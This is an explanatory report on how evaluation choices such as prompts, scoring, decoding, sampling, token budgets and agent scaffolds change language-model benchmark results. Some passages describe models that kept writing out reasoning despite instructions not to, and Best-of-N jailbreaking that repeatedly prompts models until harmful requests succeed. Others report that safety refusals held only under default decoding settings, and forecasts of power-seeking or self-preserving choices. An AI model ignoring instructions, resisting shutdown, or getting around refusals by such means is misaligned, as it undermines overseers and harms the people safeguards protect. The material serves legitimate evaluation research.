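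Evaluators may now have to work to prevent models from writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, covered models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some of them kept reasoning at length despite instructions not to. When more than 5% of a model's answers on a benchmark broke this rule, the researchers reran the test and forced the output into a fixed structure.

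Wording can still matter. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models may not need carefully made examples but can still react to the requested output format, the structure of the conversation or the available tools. Open-ended tasks seem especially sensitive. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe life on another planet and scores how far each description departs from familiar forms. GPT-6 Luna averaged 1.80 when the prompt asked it to "envision a creature" on an alien world, and 3.43 when it asked for an "organism" on a planet other than Earth. Each average comes from only ten responses, so chance may account for part of the difference. The two prompts also arguably set different tasks, since "organism" covers plants and microbes and "creature" usually doesn't.

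### The case for one prompt for every model

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmarking framework from Stanford, normally gives every model the same prompt template for a task. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) quotes HELM's designers, who wanted to steer development towards "generic language interfaces" that don't require "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that needs special wording is less useful, and its score should reflect that. A fixed prompt also requires few resources, is easy for others to reuse, and prevents developers from gaining an advantage by spending more on prompt engineering than their competitors.

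Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, object that a company building a product usually tunes the prompt for the model it has chosen. To choose well, the company needs to know how each candidate performs with a prompt suited to that model, and a shared prompt may happen to suit only one of them. HELM's rule fits neutral mode, but this kind of choice calls for best-case mode.

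Sadjoli's team, mostly at the software company SAP, and Aali's team at Stanford both tested how much the choice matters. The two studies share an author, Yifan Mai, so they are not entirely independent.

### How a prompt optimiser works

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for a better prompt automatically. For each model and task, Sadjoli and colleagues used one called TextGrad, with GPT-4o as a critic:

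1. The program starts with the existing instruction and its score on a development set of up to 100 questions.
2. The model under test answers a batch of five training questions.
3. The critic comments on the results and proposes a revised instruction.
4. The model answers the development questions with the revised instruction. The program keeps the revision only if the score rises.
5. The cycle repeats, with three revisions in each of eight rounds.

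This makes 24 revisions and up to 2,400 scored answers on the development set. The researchers then ran the instruction they had kept on the test questions.

Such a search can change whether a correct answer is marked correct, as one GSM8K problem shows. Tom has 50 trees. He plants ten and cuts down two each year for ten years, and then 30% of the trees die. The original instruction told the model to solve the problem step by step, and it correctly found that 91 trees were left. But its last sentence read "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", and the scoring program took the last number, 10, as the answer. The optimised instruction told the model to highlight the final answer at the end. The model again calculated 91, and the program marked it correct.

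Aali and colleagues used two other optimisers, BFRS and MIPROv2. BFRS collects a model's own successful answers to training questions, tries random sets of up to three as examples in the prompt, and keeps the set that scores best on a development set. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions, and uses the scores so far to predict which combination of instruction and examples to try next.

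All these methods need scored questions, but a company may have only an overall figure for each version of its chatbot, such as the share of satisfied customers. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, designed an optimiser for this situation that tries only 30 prompts in total. A language model names features that might explain the scores, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format, and rates every earlier prompt on each feature from 0 to 1. A statistical model then predicts which ratings would go with a high score, and the language model writes prompts to match those ratings.

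### What optimisation did to scores and rankings

Sadjoli and colleagues tested five anonymised models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks. Optimising the prompts raised some scores substantially. One model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, partly because the model had been returning empty values under the original prompt. Another model rose from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, becoming the best of the five on that benchmark. Optimisation also sometimes lowered scores. One model fell from 68.2% to 64.9% on consultancy questions, and when the researchers optimised the examples as well as the instruction, the same model fell from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K.

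They compared the rankings before and after optimisation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When they optimised only the instruction, tau averaged 0.23 across the eight tasks. Five models form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.23 means that about six pairs kept their order. When they also optimised the examples, on the three public benchmarks, tau averaged 0.36.

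Some of these changes in rank mean little. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% after optimisation, so a few more right or wrong answers could change their order. The researchers ran each optimisation only once and tested no reasoning models.

The study by Aali and colleagues is easier to interpret because it separates the effect of asking for reasoning from that of searching for a prompt. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. They compared HELM's usual prompt, the same instruction in the template of DSPy (a framework for building prompts), that template with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts produced by the two optimisers. The figures are average percentages across the seven benchmarks.

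| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy template | Template with chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

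The best of these methods beat HELM's prompt by 6 points on average, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 points ahead. On a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13 points below o3-mini with HELM's prompt but tied with it when given a better prompt.

Nearly all of the improvement came from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason and raised the average across models from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimisers brought the average only to 66.3%, although they added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for chain of thought. The only reasoning model, o3-mini, gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. Optimisation did more in a separate test of instruction-following, where Qwen3 4B rose from 75.3% with chain of thought to 78.8% with MIPROv2.

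These results damage HELM's approach less than the changes in ranking suggest, because a fixed prompt that allowed every model to reason would have captured most of the gain without any tuning for individual models. Letting the other models reason before answering also made their comparison with o3-mini fairer. Sadjoli's results make a stronger case for tuning each model separately, at least for business tasks with strict output formats. Since both teams mainly tested models without built-in reasoning, their figures probably overstate what the same methods would add to current models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

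### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

The problem about Tom's trees shows that a score can change while the answer stays the same. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts into 12 templates for each benchmark, varying the instructions, answer labels and ways of requesting an answer. They then tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on questions from six benchmarks using every template.

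Hua and colleagues scored most of the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. For open questions, it extracts an answer by fixed rules or counts matching words. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

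On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates, as measured by a rank correlation where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.

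| Benchmark | Models compared | Traditional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open-weight models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open-weight models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Four open-weight models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the traditional scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, so the judge made almost no difference. This supports the claim that rigid scoring was the problem elsewhere. People also marked 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions with 12 templates each), and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's.

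In an even starker case, Pushkin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, given one solved example in the prompt, scored 3.0% on GSM8K when the scoring program looked for the dataset's own answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. An evaluator who sees a huge difference between two prompts should therefore read some of the answers before concluding anything about the model.

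Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity, though. Even with the judge, the rank correlation on GPQA was only 0.50 for the four open-weight models. It rose to 0.90 when the three proprietary models were included, probably because those are clearly stronger and stay ahead under any template. A steady average score can also hide changes on individual questions. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to GPQA, only 52% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Evaluators have to account for such changes in a worst-case test, though they can ignore them in a neutral one.

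The 12 templates also didn't test whether asking for reasoning matters. On the medical calculations, Aali and colleagues compared prompts with and without chain of thought while keeping the instructions and examples the same. GPT-4o averaged 26.8% with chain of thought and 19.9% without. HELM scored both the same way, so rigid scoring probably doesn't explain the gap.

Whether a format error should count depends on the purpose of the test. In one of Sadjoli's business tasks, a model had to return a database query in JSON, a strict data format. It surrounded its JSON with explanations and scored zero. With the optimised prompt, it returned only the JSON and scored 60% on the same question. The zero is misleading if the test is meant to show whether the model understands such queries, but a company whose software has to read the output would be right to count it as a failure.

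### Selection bias and held-out sets

Chance affects every measured accuracy, so a search for the best prompt favours prompts whose scores chance has raised. In Ku's experiment, chance produced what looked like a prompt effect. On a separate exam of 77 questions, one small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, and the difference was statistically significant. On the 1,037 questions, the model scored 63%, 62% and 63% with the same prompts. If an evaluator tests eight models at the usual 5% level and prompts have no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in three.

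Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and all 20 have the same true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score therefore averages about 70 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 78.6%, even though no prompt is better than any other. It would average about 81% with 100 prompts, and about 73% with 20 prompts and 1,000 questions.

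In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is ρ, the winner's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best score averages about 76%. The human marking by Hua and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic values, with a measure of agreement between templates that ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.7, the best score would average about 75%.

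The excess arises because the evaluator uses the same answers to choose the winner and to score it. If the evaluator runs the winning prompt on 100 new questions, its expected score is 70% again, since luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. A tuned prompt therefore needs a held-out set. An evaluator using an optimiser should divide the questions into a training set for proposing prompts, a development set for choosing among them and a held-out set for the final score. The held-out score still has a standard error of 4.6 points, but it is no longer biased upwards. The bias returns if the evaluator looks at the result, revises the prompt and tests again on the same questions.

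The studies above took this precaution to different degrees. In Aali's experiments, neither optimiser saw the test questions, but the headline figures use whichever of the five methods scored best on the test for each model, which introduces a little selection bias. For a model with about 77% accuracy on 1,000 questions, choosing among five equally good methods would add at most about 1.5 points on average. A bias of that size casts doubt on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported move from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 points ahead, but it is too small to explain GPT-4o's lead of more than 6 points on GSM8K. *Think Fast* also reports the best-performing technique for each combination of model and benchmark.

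Sadjoli's database-query task has a more serious flaw. It had only 56 examples, and all of them went into the test set, including the ones used to tune the prompt. The largest gain on that task, from 62.5% to 72.6%, may therefore partly reflect a prompt fitted to the test examples.

Lin and colleagues' optimiser returns the prompt that scores highest on a fixed set of questions, usually 250 per task. If 30 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70%, the highest-scoring one would appear up to 6 points more accurate than it is. This matters less for their purpose, which is to compare search methods with the same budget, than it would for quoting the winning score as the model's ability.

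Selection bias also limits what evaluators can conclude from a best-case test. A legitimate success on a single task still counts, however many prompts were tried. But an accuracy figure is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates isn't a safe lower bound until the evaluator has checked it on new questions. Unequal searches can also make identical models look different. In the example above, two identical models could appear almost 9 points apart if one developer tries 20 prompts and the other tries one. Aali and colleagues warn that optimised prompts could encourage leaderboard gaming unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt allowed, report the search budget or summarise results over several prompts.

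A held-out set protects only against choosing a prompt that happens to work well on particular questions. It can't reveal over-optimisation against the grader. If a scoring program always takes the last number in an answer, a prompt that suits this rule will do just as well on new questions.

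## Experiments on decoding, repeated sampling and token budgets

After choosing a prompt, an evaluator still has to decide how to sample tokens, how many answers to draw and when to stop a long run. The experiments in this section keep the model and tasks the same and change only these settings.

### From many answers to one result

Greedy decoding means running the model at a temperature of 0. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from that group. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and p is 0.9, top-p sampling drops the third and draws from the other two with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22.

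An evaluator who draws several answers also needs a rule for scoring them. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-n sampling uses a selector, such as a reward model, to pick one. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k answers is correct, which is equivalent to using a selector that knows the correct answer.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose a single sample from a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various other wrong answers the remaining 15%. A majority vote over a very large number of samples is almost always wrong, because that particular wrong answer is the most common. But pass@10 is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%.

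| Method | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | How the model does when sampling adds no randomness |
| Average over single samples | How often a user who asks once gets a correct answer |
| Majority vote | What a user can get from many answers without being able to check them |
| Best-of-n with a selector | What a user can get with an imperfect checker |
| pass@k | How often k attempts include a correct answer |

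### Changing only the decoding

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They drew between 16 and 128 answers per question, depending on the benchmark. Each cell below gives the greedy score followed by the average over the sampled runs.

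| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Greedy decoding helped most in programming, probably because one badly sampled token can break a program. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, the decoding method changed which of two models scored higher. With greedy decoding, Qwen2 scored 23.7 and Llama 3 scored 23.5. With sampling, Qwen2 scored 16.1 and Llama 3 scored 18.4.

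A single sampled run can also mislead. Qwen2's best run on HumanEval scored 27.4 points higher than its worst, and the gap for GPT-4-Turbo was 11.0 points. On MMLU-Redux, no model's runs differed by more than 2.8 points. Song and colleagues attribute this stability to the small number of possible answers in a multiple-choice test. Test size must also matter, since chance variation averages out better over MMLU-Redux's 3,000 questions than over HumanEval's 164.

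One of their examples is weaker evidence for greedy decoding than it looks, because the greedy answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if he ends up paying more than $10 per class. How many classes can he miss? With greedy decoding, Qwen2 gave the correct answer, four, while 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. But it got four by calculating that each class cost $6 and subtracting 6 from 10. The correct method is to divide $60 by $10, which shows that he must attend at least six classes. Greedy decoding tends to repeat the same solution on every run, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

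Later experiments don't show a general advantage for greedy decoding. *EVALOOOP* (2025) measures how many rounds of a repeated coding exercise a model can sustain. Thirteen models averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Greedy decoding can be worse for models that reason at length because they are more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compressed to about 2 bits per weight. With greedy decoding, it scored 60.6%, and 28.8% of its answers fell into loops. At a temperature of 0.6, it looped less and scored 65.0%. The effect may be smaller without this compression. A smaller model with the same compression scored 16–17% at both settings.

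Some evaluators therefore use different decoding settings for reasoning models and standard ones. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) used a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and greedy decoding for standard models, following the guidelines of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

Many commercial models no longer let evaluators choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding throughout, but 33 models rejected or ignored the temperature setting. For the same reason, *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) didn't impose one temperature on reasoning models from different providers. A single wrong answer from a model whose temperature can't be set may just be an unlucky draw, but evaluators can still run each question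 several times and report the spread.

Decoding also affects safety tests. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the safety scores of open-weight chat models held only under default decoding settings. Anyone who runs such a model can change those settings, so a refusal rate measured under the defaults is weak evidence of how the model will behave when other people run it.

### How success grows with more samples

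In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solved. Coverage is pass@k averaged over a benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B on CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
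| Pythia 160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite (repairing real software) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

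The figure for Pythia, a tiny model, may overstate its ability. MATH scoring checks only the final answer, and many answers are small whole numbers, so a model that makes 10,000 guesses will get some right by luck. Software tests are harder to pass by accident, and all eight Pythia models still had zero coverage on CodeContests after 10,000 samples.

High coverage is useful only if the correct answer can be identified among the wrong ones. When Llama 3 8B answered MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from majority voting or reward models was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Selectors can still help when there are only a few samples. Song and colleagues found that using a reward model to choose among eight Llama 3 answers beat GPT-4-Turbo's single answers on GSM8K, though a perfect selector would have done far better.

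To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually draw N answers, more than k, and count the correct ones, C. They then calculate the chance that a random group of k recorded answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

If 2 of 100 answers are correct, the estimate for pass@50 is 75%. Putting the observed 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^50 would give 64%. This simpler method underestimates pass@50 on average, because an evaluator who sees no successes records zero for a task that the model can sometimes solve.

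### Why the average hides the shape of the curve

Two models with the same average success rate can benefit differently from repeated sampling. If a model has a 2% chance of success on every task, its pass@50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If another model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is also 2%, but its pass@50 is only 43.5%. With more samples, the first model approaches 100%, while the second can never exceed 50%. An evaluator who wants to predict the effect of repeated attempts therefore needs the success rate on each task.

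On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average over a benchmark often improves much more slowly. Brown's team found that this formula fitted most of their curves, though not all of them closely:

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

This is a power law, where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the left-hand side, so a success rate of 50% rises to 71% with ten times as many attempts and to 84% with a hundred times as many.

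Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential curves can average out to a power law. Repeated attempts soon solve the easy tasks, so the remaining failures come from tasks with very low success rates. Suppose the single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts. If every task had a success rate of 50%, the failure rate after ten attempts would be 0.1%. They proved that the average follows a power law for large k only if the density of tasks near a zero success rate also follows a power law.

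Attack success grows in a similar way. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests and fitted the same formula to the share of requests that succeeded. The formula fitted many models well and let the researchers forecast results with ten times fewer samples. For GPT-4o, success seemed to rise slightly faster than the formula predicts. For Llama 3 8B, it rose faster than any power law because every request in the test succeeded within the available attempts, leaving no long tail of hard cases.

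*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law. According to the paper, the switch to exponential growth that others had reported at large N may result from the limited size of the datasets. This is plausible because a test with a few hundred requests has a hardest one, and once attackers have made enough attempts to succeed even on that, the remaining failures disappear exponentially. Real use has no fixed list of requests, so a curve fitted to a small benchmark can be wrong when extrapolated far beyond the data.

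An alternative is to model how success rates vary across tasks and calculate the curve from that model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which the true exponent b was known, and their estimates of b had about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve-fitting.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

When a model is in public use, people send it a huge number of different requests, and a few of those may be far more likely than the rest to bring out bad behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how bad the worst of these will be from a much smaller test. It works as follows:

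1. The evaluator collects a set of requests, say 1,000, that resemble those the model will receive.
2. For each request, the evaluator estimates the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can be well below 1%, so most of the requests may never produce it in the test.
3. The evaluator converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest.
4. The evaluator fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
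5. Extending the line gives the score expected for the top request in 10,000 or 100,000, which the evaluator converts back into a probability.

In a made-up example with 1,000 requests, the top 1% starts at a probability p of 0.01% and the top 0.1% starts at 0.1%, so −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and on the assumption that the tail has a particular shape, called Gumbel.

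The same line also gives forecasts of the share of requests whose probability of a bad response exceeds a chosen threshold, and of the chance that at least one response is bad when the model answers each request once. That chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce a bad response. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad response, it is 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability that the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the information. Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

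The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. The chance that a model gives any useful harmful answer is closer to what a developer wants to know, but estimating it requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that did this, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, and their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions,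 with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended use.

This method suits rare but serious behaviour, which a neutral test can easily miss. Its main weakness is that it assumes future requests come from the same source as the test requests, which is false when attackers learn from earlier failures. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because generating the billions of requests needed to check them at the scale of a realistic deployment would have cost too much.

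### Token budgets for long tasks

Evaluators usually limit an agent's run by tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. The scaffold keeps feeding earlier steps back to the model, so the total can reach millions of tokens even when the model writes little.

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published a comparison of older and newer models on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage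 points.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work at AISI to seven benchmarks. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused AISI data on an overlapping set of models that included Claude Mythos Preview. When a run grew too long for a model's input, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. The researchers let models submit answers repeatedly and ran each task several times.

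The researchers counted a curve as flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. The gains below are averages across models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain | Had the curve flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | For some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | No, for all six models |
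| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Mostly for the older models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | For most models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | Yes, within the usual budget |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50M | – | No, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated attack) | – | 100M | – | For two of five models |

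A small gain doesn't always mean that a curve is nearly flat. On TerminalBench, the largest budget was only 37% above the usual one, and a gain of 1.3 points from that increase is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about 1 point per tenfold increase.

On The Last Ones, the curve for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flattened because the model stopped making progress early in the attack. The newest model, a later version of Mythos Preview, levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. In separate tests, that version finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it in April 2026.

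Other researchers have found that gains level off at much smaller budgets. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested agents that judge scientific ideas, allowing them up to 15, 30 or 50 messages. Most improved substantially when allowed more messages, but the GPT models tended to level off sooner than the Claude models. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance in long runs plateaued and then often became unstable, as the accumulated history overwhelmed the agent. AISI's software summarised old steps, which may be why its curves kept rising for longer.

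### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget for one long run or divide it among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Starting afresh helps little on mathematical problems that require long work if each run has too few tokens to finish.

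Whether many short attempts solve more tasks than one long attempt depends on how success rates are distributed across tasks. AISI describes a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five attempts with 2 million tokens each use as many tokens as one with 50 million. If every task had a 5% success rate, at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed on 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. If the model always solved the easiest 5% of tasks and never solved the others, the 25 attempts would still solve 5%.

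### When a large budget is a fair test

A large token budget is fair if the people whose behaviour the test represents could afford it. Attempts with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal group could easily pay that, so a low score at 2 million tokens would understate what the group could do. But a score at 50 million tokens would be a poor guide to what a patient gets from a medical chatbot after one question.

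Feedback has to be realistic too. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen's team told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A programmer can get such feedback by running software tests, and a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but someone with an open question in history or medicine usually can't get it. Even in runs without feedback, the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

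Failed attempts may also be riskier for an attacker in reality than in a test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice the first few failures and block the attacker. In that case, pass@k with a large k overstates the danger. If the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target software, the failures stay hidden, so a large k is reasonable.

AISI normally caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. It measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the two newest models were well above the trend. AISI acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do.

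The token cap also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For the best current models, the estimated task length rises from about 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since the longest task in the suite takes a human expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. But a fixed token cap cuts off long tasks first. AISI compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on 289 hacking and software tasks and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

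McFadyen's team recommends comparing models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. When the decision is about one dangerous ability, the evaluator can raise the budget until the curve flattens or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would pay.

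## Experiments on tools, agent scaffolds and API settings

Two evaluators can give the same model the same task and the same budget of 50 million tokens and still get different scores if their scaffolds differ. In a long task, the model receives only the text its scaffold passes on and can act only through the tools the scaffold offers.

### Inside an agent's loop

Suppose an agent has to find out why a website keeps crashing. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and instructions for using them. The model replies with a command to open the server's error log, and the scaffold adds the log to the next prompt. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

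| Choice | Common options | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line alone, or also a browser, a search engine and a file editor | Some tasks are slow or impossible without the right tool |
| Action format | Parsed text or function calling | A badly formatted action wastes a step |
| Context management | Keep everything, drop the oldest steps or summarise them | The agent may lose what it has learned |
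| Reasoning effort | From none to the maximum | More thought per action, at a higher cost |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and computer memory | A run can end before a workable approach succeeds |

With parsed text, the scaffold searches the model's text output for a command in an agreed format. With function calling, the model names a tool and its inputs in a structured form, which the API (the interface through which programs call the model) passes on separately from the text.

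El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that all these settings are part of what an agent test measures. The task description matters too, because if it omits a file path that the grader requires, the test measures how well the agent guesses that path.

### METR's post-training study of 2024

METR made an early attempt to measure the effect of such choices in March 2024. Its example protocol asked developers to leave a safety margin for improvements made after a test, and METR wanted a rough idea of how large those improvements could be. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, ranging from repairing servers and building a simple web service to estimating unknown quantities and answering hard science questions with a browser. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be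 at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

METR had built four scaffolds over the previous year:

- The basic scaffold offered a command line and Python, and parsed actions from the model's text.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's chat format and function calling.
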